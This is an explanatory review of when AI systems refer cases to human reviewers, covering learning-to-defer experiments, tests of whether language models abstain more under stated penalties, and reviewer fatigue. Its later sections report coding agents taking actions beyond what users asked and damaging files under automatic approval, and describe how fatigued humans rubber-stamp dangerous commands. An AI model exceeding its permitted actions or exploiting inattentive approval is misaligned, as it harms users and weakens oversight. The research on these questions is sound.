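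Yu and colleagues ran a more direct test with unequal harms. Their model forecast warm days on the Columbia River from weather and river-flow data. They kept the model fixed while comparing referral policies on 1,208 days from 2015 onward. The reviewer was simulated and always right.

| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Model alone | about 2.6 |
| Two learning-to-defer methods | 1.05 and 1.31 |
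| Review every day | 1.00 |
| Model alone, with a warning threshold suited to the costs | 0.60 |
| Learned estimate of the model's errors | 0.57 |
| Chow's rule, using the model's own probabilities | 0.42 |

The two learning-to-defer methods cost more than reviewing every day, but this wasn't a fair test of joint training. The researchers fixed the model's answers, trained the referral rule on 707 examples with losses that count all errors equally, and used the unequal costs only to choose the threshold.

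The learned error estimate ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), yet it led to higher costs. At these costs, the system should refer a "cool" forecast if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The estimate came from only 1,195 examples, about 98 of them errors, which is too few to estimate such small probabilities well. As Yu and colleagues raised the cost of a miss from 1 to 500 without retraining, referrals rose from 1.7% of days and levelled off at 44%. About 45% of the test days were cool, so the system was probably referring nearly every day that the model called cool. A developer can easily change the threshold, but this works only where the probabilities are accurate.

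The "model alone" rows show that the AI's answers should change with the costs too. Lowering the warning threshold cut the cost from about 2.6 to 0.60 without any reviewer. When the simulated reviewer was right only 70% of the time, referrals reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 84.2%. They also reduced the cost to 1.56 by preventing expensive misses, but that is still more than the 0.60 achieved without a reviewer. On a day with a 30% chance of warmth, keeping a "cool" forecast costs 30 units on average, asking this reviewer costs 10.6, and issuing a warning costs 2.1. A system that can only move its referral threshold will send the reviewer cases that it could have settled at lower cost by changing its answer.

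Retraining is more useful when the AI has specialized. If it learned mainly from cases the expert gets wrong, and a higher fee means it must now handle cases it used to leave to the expert, changing the threshold won't teach it how.

### What the training data must contain

Learning to defer usually needs both the correct answer and the expert's own decision for each training example. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, several radiologists might agree on the correct label for a chest X-ray, while the expert is another radiologist. Collecting both is expensive. In the crowd-worker experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had expert labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict the expert's errors and used it to fill in the missing labels for the other 50,000. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier work generally assumed developers could collect expert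 data without a budget limit, and it makes choosing which experts to query part of the training. Records of expert decisions also go out of date if reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows.

The costs must be determined separately from the training loss. Yu and colleagues describe their 100:3:1 ratio as illustrative, not as a measured cost to the fishery, and training with a consistent loss would optimize for a badly chosen ratio just as well as for a good one.

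Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with offensive tweets shows how treating all errors as equally costly can hide a harm. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the AI alone and 3 for a simulated expert. When the system chose whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 45 points, and their method did not reduce it significantly. The training objective counted every error as 1, whoever wrote the tweet, so it did not penalize the gap.

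## Do language models refer more when told that mistakes cost more?

Developers can also state the penalty for a mistake in a language model's prompt, which requires no training. Researchers have mostly tested this with factual questions that the model can answer or decline, so the results are about abstention rather than referral. Models often decline more when the prompt gives them a clear way to do so, but many barely change their behavior when the stated penalty rises.

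### Adding the scoring rule to the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose adding the scoring rule to the questions of existing tests. Their *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the published version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under a typical instruction, the model should abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct, and abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for an error, so R is 3.

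Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, under rules that set how confident a model had to be to answer. The rules were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. In all cases but one, the models declined more as the required confidence rose. They also scored better when the prompt stated the rule. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22.

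At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models averaged less than zero, the score for declining every question. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models responded to the rule, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, although a negative score could also come from a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right but applies the rule badly.

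They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the prompt didn't state a rule, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved the average score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. A developer who publishes scores under stated rules therefore has less reason to avoid such safeguards.

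### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less to higher penalties. Their framework, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts 0.1 to 100 points for an error. At the lowest penalty, a model should answer if it is more than 9% sure, and at the highest only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. The tests ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

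Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and compared each decision with the best one for that stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, ten models made that best decision between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Whether models refer more may depend on which payoff changes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini factual questions and told it the payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and declining. They then multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time. The shares in the last column are calculated from their published error rates.

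| Correct | Wrong | Declining | Confidence needed to justify answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | none is enough | 43% |

Making the penalty for errors 100 times as large had no visible effect, whereas a large reward for declining cut the share of questions the model answered by more than a third. The model still answered far too many. When declining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, it should decline every question, however sure it is. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number barely changed its behavior, which is consistent with the threshold rule.

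### Wording that offers a way to decline

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon separated the effect of offering a way to decline from that of the threshold. Some prompts included the rule that Kalai and colleagues used. Others also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of 500 questions declined by 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters).

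| Prompt | No rule | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At R = 3, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Increasing the required confidence from 50% to 90%, which takes R from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it. Someone who tested only the bottom row at R = 9 could easily conclude that these models were responding to the penalty.

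Abstention was already at 93%, so it could not rise much. But with the line, four other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention still rose by at most 3.4 points.

A flat rate could also be rational. A model that gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should decline everything at all three ratios. OLMo 3, one of the four small models, declined 97% of questions at R = 1 and got only 32% of those right when it had to answer them. Declining them all was therefore better than answering them all, though a model that could separate its right answers from its wrong ones would have done better still.

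Reversals are harder to justify, because a model that declines a question at R = 1 should also decline it at R = 9, unless the stated threshold changes how likely it thinks its answer is to be right. Without the "I abstain" line, the models went back and forth between answering and declining on an average of 13.5% of questions as the threshold rose. For one version, the figure was 40%.

Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At R = 3, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, without mentioning costs, produced a rate of 55%.

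Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated level. Their first prompt worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that led to the most declined questions when the stated level was 100%. Some wordings therefore make Gemma respond to the stated level, but a developer who tried only one could easily miss them.

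Zong and colleagues found that general advice also affects how often GPT-5 mini answers. It answered 68% of questions with the original prompt and 56% when they added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs were the same in both prompts.

### Supplying the chance of being right

A model that doesn't follow a stated threshold may be unable to estimate how likely its answers are to be right, or it may estimate this well but fail to apply the threshold. Researchers can separate these problems by telling the model the probability that its answer is right.

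Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold had almost no effect on how often they declined ordinary questions. Their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

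DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran similar tests on decisions that a model could escalate to a human. Each prompt described a case and gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. One such hint was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The prompts in the first test did not mention costs. For each of eight models, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which implies a cost ratio.

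| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even for a perfectly accurate model. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. An organization that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally switch from treating a missed referral as ten times as harmful as an unneeded one to treating the two as about equally harmful.

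DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as escalating, so R is 3 and the required accuracy is 75%. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
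| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Qwen improved only when it was both told the costs of mistakes and allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points when told the costs alone, although the paper's introduction says that stating costs alone has no effect. OpenAI doesn't let users turn off GPT-5-mini's reasoning entirely, which may explain why the costs alone helped.

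These gains are encouraging but don't show that either model was following the ratio. Both started with thresholds well below 75%, so any prompt that made them more cautious would have raised their scores. A more demanding test would give the same ratio to Llama 4 Maverick, which should then escalate less. Testing other ratios would also help, since the prompting tests used only one.

### Moral dilemmas

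In an appendix, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report a side test on autonomous-vehicle dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. The six models escalated 68% to 98% of cases when the prompt included an accuracy hint, and 71% to 100% when it didn't. The researchers take these rates as a sign that the models recognize ethical uncertainty.

Low accuracy is a simpler explanation for most of it. With the hint, the models' predictions matched the respondents' choices only 61% to 70% of the time. Five of the six models had thresholds of 81% or more on ordinary tasks, so at that level of accuracy they would probably have escalated most hotel bookings too. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, had an accuracy of 61% and a usual threshold of 56%, so it should have escalated less than half the time, but it escalated 68% of the time. This is some evidence that the moral content mattered, though it comes from one model.

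The appendix doesn't vary how much harm a mistake does, so it can't show whether models would refer more moral questions if mistakes did more harm. Comparing moral and factual cases with the same expected accuracy would be a good start.

### Whether confidence drives the decision

Models that respond weakly to a stated threshold may still use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The earlier probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was more likely to answer than to abstain once its confidence passed about 77%, though the prompt had included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

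One experiment tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing Gemma's internal activity along a direction that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. The effect is large, but the experiment defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent the decision to abstain, which makes the result weaker evidence about confidence itself.

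When the prompts stated a required confidence between 0% and 100%, GPT-4o declined to answer more often as that level rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a required level of only 46%. Moon notes that it declined 47% of questions when the required level was 10%. It should have declined none of them, because each question had four options and the best guess should always have at least a 25% chance of being right.

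The prompt may be partly responsible. It described declining as a request for advice from an "oracle" and mentioned no penalty for asking, so a model might reasonably ask more often than the stated level requires. Kumaran and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unneeded abstentions. Adding a penalty for asking would make it easy to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why the findings differ

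Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models, but GPT-5-mini appears in four of the studies and reacted quite differently in each.

| Study | Change to the prompt | GPT-5-mini's response |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | From no rule to "never abstain" | Declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty raised from 0.1 to 100 | Little change |
| Zong and colleagues | Penalty raised from 1 to 100 | Little change |
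| Zong and colleagues | Reward for declining raised from 0.4 to 40 | Answered 43% of questions instead of 69% |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Added that an error costs four times as much as escalating | Right choice in 75.8% of cases instead of 64.7% |

GPT-5-mini can change how often it declines. It followed a direct instruction almost perfectly and responded to a reward for declining, but not to a larger penalty for errors. This may help explain why Kalai and colleagues found a larger response than Wang and colleagues did. Kalai's prompts raised the reward for declining and stated the required probability, while Wang's varied only the penalty for an error.

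This explanation has two problems. Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they described the rule as a penalty, although only in a small check. Moon used their reward wording and found that it made almost no difference to small models. Perhaps only stronger models can use a stated threshold, and only under some wordings. The studies also used questions of very different difficulty, and none varied the models, wording and questions together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

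### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a stated ratio, a developer can ask how confident it is and use ordinary software to decide whether to refer. When Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored better at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

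They conclude that the models' confidence is often useful, but that the models don't use it. The results on this test don't really support the claim that the confidence is useful. All ten models still scored below zero with the outside threshold, so declining everything would have been better. Their calibration errors ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Most of the improvement probably came from answering less, which would have helped even if the confidence figures had been meaningless.

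Moon first corrected the confidence estimates using questions with known answers. At R = 1, the small models then answered 46% of questions under the outside threshold, compared with 7% under the "I abstain" format, and scored higher than they did under that format. At R = 3, the two methods did not clearly differ. When the corrections came from a different set of questions, about more popular topics, the models answered too many questions and scored lower at R = 3 than they would have by always declining.

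In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the first copy's answers. On trivia questions like those in its training, the share of questions answered rose from 20% to 31%, and the error rate on those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a different set of questions, the second copy still improved on the original model's corrected confidence, but the system scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

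With an outside threshold, the system never answers more questions as R rises. The answers may still not be worth giving, and a developer has to check the estimates again whenever the kind of question changes.

### Training a model to follow the ratio

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. Afterward, the model made the right choice at least 98% of the time in every test. The tests set the cost of a mistake at six levels, from 2 to 50 times the cost of escalating, and included a type of decision that wasn't in the training examples.

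When the researchers removed the accuracy hint, performance fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it the useful skill of applying a ratio, but not how to estimate its chance of being right, which it would need in most real cases because they don't come with an accuracy figure.

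Terven and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a model answers practice questions and receives a score for each reply. After training, raising the required confidence from 65% to 85% lowered the share of trivia questions answered by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a comparison group whose training scores did not depend on the required confidence, so linking the two did not visibly improve control over how often the model answered. Results varied widely between training runs, and the researchers call this part of the study inconclusive.

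The training method may explain the weak response. It generates eight replies to the same question and rewards those that score above the average of the others. With a required confidence of 65%, a correct answer earns 0.35 points and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 1 point in both cases, so the required confidence affects what the model learns only when it declines to answer in at least one of the eight replies.

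Moon trained OLMo 3 at required confidence levels of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four levels, it answered fewer questions as the required confidence rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a required confidence of 75%.

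### Newer models

The models in these tests are older than today's top-ranked models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, includes newer models. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for declining, so R is 1.

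On a leaderboard from before the November 2026 releases, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. These figures imply it answered about 24% of questions incorrectly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. If it gave the same answers when R was 3, its score would be about −5, lower than if it had declined every question. It might decline more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but the index uses only one ratio, so it can't test this.

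Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the best score, 1%. A model that small presumably achieves this by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and perhaps also many it could answer correctly.

### What a test of stated costs should report

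Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. The same information would be useful for referrals.

To measure how a model responds to stated costs, an evaluator should run the same cases at several cost ratios and count the reversals as well as the change in the referral rate. Each run should also include a version of the prompt that offers a referral without mentioning costs. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake an effect like that of the "I abstain" line for a response to the ratio. Repeating the test with a few paraphrases would show how much the result depends on the wording.

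The rate and the response can both look right while the system refers the wrong cases. Suppose a system acts like Policy A from the 1,000-case example when R is 5, and refers 300 more cases when the prompt raises R to 50. If it chooses them as well as Policy B does, the total harm at R = 50 is 452. If it chooses them at random, it catches only about 7 of the 20 cases that Policy A missed, and the total is about 1,030, slightly less than the 1,070 it would have caused by ignoring the new ratio. Publishing the counts of missed and unneeded referrals at each ratio would show how well the system chose the extra cases.

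Evaluators also need to define what counts as a referral. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, a language model grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these did not abstain in the first sentence. In a factual quiz, a vague reply that never commits to an answer may be close enough to abstaining, but when a case is supposed to go to a person, a referral counts only if the system sends the case.

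## What does an unneeded referral cost once reviewers tire?

The calculations so far count every unneeded referral as one unit of harm, whether it is the first of the day or the four-hundredth. But an unneeded referral can do harm in three separate ways. It takes the reviewer's time, it may keep somebody waiting for the answer, and it may make the reviewer less attentive to the referrals that follow.

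The first cost is about the same for every case. At the content-moderation company Zefr, it was about 65 cents.

Delay grows with volume because cases have to queue. In the simplest standard queue model, with random arrivals and one reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour, an answer takes 6 minutes on average when 10 cases arrive each hour, 30 minutes when 18 arrive, and an hour when 19 arrive. The delay may not matter for videos awaiting moderation overnight, but a coding agent waiting for permission can hold up its user's whole task.

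The third cost depends on R. If tired reviewers approve things they would have stopped when fresh, unneeded referrals lead to harm in cases the AI was right to refer. A count of missed referrals leaves these harms out, because the AI did refer those cases.

### The 1,000 cases with tired reviewers

In the 1,000-case example, 50 cases need a person. Policy A refers 100 cases, including 30 of those 50, and Policy B refers 400, including 48 of them. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the needed referrals when they get 100 in total, but only 60% when they get 400.

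| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals | 20 | 2 |
| Needed referrals that reviewers get wrong | 1.5 | 19.2 |
| Harms getting through | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Unneeded referrals | 70 | 352 |
| Total harm at R = 50 | 1,145 | 1,412 |
| Total harm at R = 50 with perfect reviewers | 1,070 | 452 |

Policy B now prevents only 0.3 more harms than A but makes 282 more unneeded referrals. It is worth choosing over A only if R exceeds 940, compared with 15.7 when reviewers are perfect.

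Even then, a policy between A and B would be better. If the catch rate falls evenly as referrals rise from 100 to 400, and 6% of the additional cases need a person throughout that range, a policy that refers 250 cases lets 19.8 harms through, fewer than either A or B. It also makes 141 fewer unneeded referrals than B.

The same assumptions give a cost for each extra referral. Every additional referral lowers the catch rate by about 0.12 percentage points. The full cost of an unneeded one is therefore

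1 + R × m × s,

where m is the number of needed cases among the referrals and s is the drop in the catch rate. With R at 50, this is 2.75 units at 100 referrals and 3.8 units at 400. A missed referral then does only 18 times as much harm as an unneeded one at the lower volume, and 13 times as much at the higher one. No single cost ratio is right for both.

These results depend heavily on the assumed catch rates. With R at 50, Policy B is still better than A if reviewers catch more than 71% of needed cases at 400 referrals. So it matters how quickly real reviewers lose attention, and why.

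### Alert fatigue in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors override (dismiss) most of the warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90% and found that the rate stayed high even after software changes greatly reduced the number of alerts.

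An override can be the right decision, though. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a review of patient records found that only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often override their alerts, so this share is probably lower than usual. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and that only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes. An override rate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the overrides do, or of whether fatigue causes them.

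Studies that compare different numbers of alerts are more informative. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, including more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median of 3.2 accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other factors, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If that relationship is causal, increasing reminders from three to four per visit reduces the total number accepted by about 7%.

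Repetition also seemed to reduce acceptance. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was 5 percentage points higher, the acceptance rate was 10% lower. But clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less responsive, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after their launch. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

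This pattern suggests that clinicians stop paying attention because too many alerts contain nothing useful, and not mainly because they are tired. If reviewers respond to AI referrals the same way, Policy B's low share of needed referrals (12%, compared with 30% for Policy A) is a problem in addition to its volume. However, the study compared different clinicians rather than the same clinicians under different loads, so differences between their patients may explain part of the result.

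Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a systematic review that found no link between alert volume and override rates. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, each additional message per week reduced clinicians' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%, which would lower a 50% chance of recall to 37%.

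### Approval requests from AI agents

Coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people can stop paying close attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The largest measurement appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. An outside vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

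The drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer on a real project. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which supported the change to its product.

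Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Fewer prompts don't always lead to closer review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group began by setting standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the published figures imply that the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, while the first group blocked about 60%. Of the 148 overreaching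 actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had personally approved 133.

Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so this is weak evidence about fatigue. It does show that reviews can be worse even when the queue is shorter. People who checked all 18 actions also did much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved to be blocked, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine prompts. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but the contrast fits the medical evidence about uninformative alerts.

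Some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If Policy B's referrals led its reviewers to approve everything, all 50 harms would get through, as many as if the AI had never referred anything.

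Users who approve actions automatically may still oversee the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer who treats every approval as proof that the referral was unneeded could therefore train an agent to stop asking about dangerous actions.

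### Fatigue inside learning to defer

Methods for learning to defer usually assume that the expert's accuracy doesn't change with workload. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their method, FALCON, works through sessions of 100 or 200 images. The expert's accuracy depends on how many images the system has already referred in the session. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls along the curve

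floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + exp(k(n − n₀))),

where n is the number of referrals so far, n₀ is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%. Over a session of 100 images, the expert would be right 96% of the time after 20 referrals, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

Since each referral makes the expert less accurate on later ones, the system can't decide each case separately. FALCON therefore uses reinforcement learning. The system receives the image and the number of referrals so far, and earns a point for every correct final answer. During training, it also incurs a penalty if the number of referrals falls outside a target range. This way, it can learn to save the expert's attention for the images that need it most.

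Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, using simulated experts and photographs in 100 categories. The table shows each method's average accuracy, as a percentage, across all coverage levels when the methods were trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern.

| Expert's fatigue | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 |
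| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON led the next-best method by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image datasets with a range of fatigue patterns. Its lead grew as fatigue became more severe.

One test took its fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the expert was still simulated, so the test shows only that the method can handle a curve of that shape. The radiologists' decline per case was about as steep as in the 1,000-case example, but that example continues the decline for another 300 cases, and no radiologist in the study read that many in a row.

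Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every image as equally tiring, although hard cases presumably tire reviewers more. In their model, experts recover only between sessions, so breaks within a session have no effect. FALCON also counts every error as equally harmful, so it would need a different reward to penalize missed referrals more than unneeded ones.

### Unequal costs and limited capacity

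An earlier method, DeCCaF, does weight errors unequally, and it also limits how many cases each reviewer can take. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues tested it on suspicious applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. They counted accepting a fraudulent application as 3.5, 17.5 or 88 times as bad as rejecting a legitimate one.

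DeCCaF first estimates how likely an application is to be fraudulent and how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. Training gives more weight to more harmful errors and needs only one analyst's past decision on each application, while many earlier methods need a decision from everyone on the team. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once, such as a day's applications, within each analyst's limit. If the system assigned cases one at a time, easy cases could fill the best analyst's day before the hard ones arrived.

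DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across the tests. With the middle cost ratio and the smaller set of suspicious applications, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 cases under DeCCaF, 3.63 under an established learning-to-defer method, 4.0 under random assignment and 4.58 under the classifier alone. DeCCaF was clearly better than the established method in five of six settings. In the sixth, with the 88-to-1 ratio, it did no better than random assignment. At that ratio, its estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were no better than chance.

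The classifier had to take about a tenth of the cases in every test, so the tests are better evidence about which analyst should get a case than about whether to refer it. Alves and colleagues also kept each analyst's error rates the same from the first case to the last. A hard limit is only a rough substitute for fatigue, but it has a similar effect on the harm an unneeded referral does. When the team is full, an unneeded referral displaces another case. If that case had a 6% chance of needing a person and R is 50, leaving it to the AI does 3 units of harm on average.

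### A simulation in which safety peaks below full referral

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while handling a coding agent's requests for approval. Turan labeled 125 possible actions as safe, needing approval or deserving to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and the simulation referred every action above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a set number of cases. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

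| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest referral rate | Danger getting through at that rate | Danger getting through if every action is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, referring every action lets more dangerous actions through than referring about two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and says that the result follows from it. A reviewer starts to tire after 25 cases, and their detection rate falls until the 65th, after which they miss four in five dangerous actions for the rest of the list. This decline is about 17 times as fast as the radiologists'. However, the assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is optimistic, because Anthropic's testers did make mistakes.

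The safest referral rates in the table are poor targets for other systems. Turan labeled 66% of the actions in his data dangerous, so even a perfect filter would refer that share. For an agent that does mostly routine work, the safest rate would probably be far lower.

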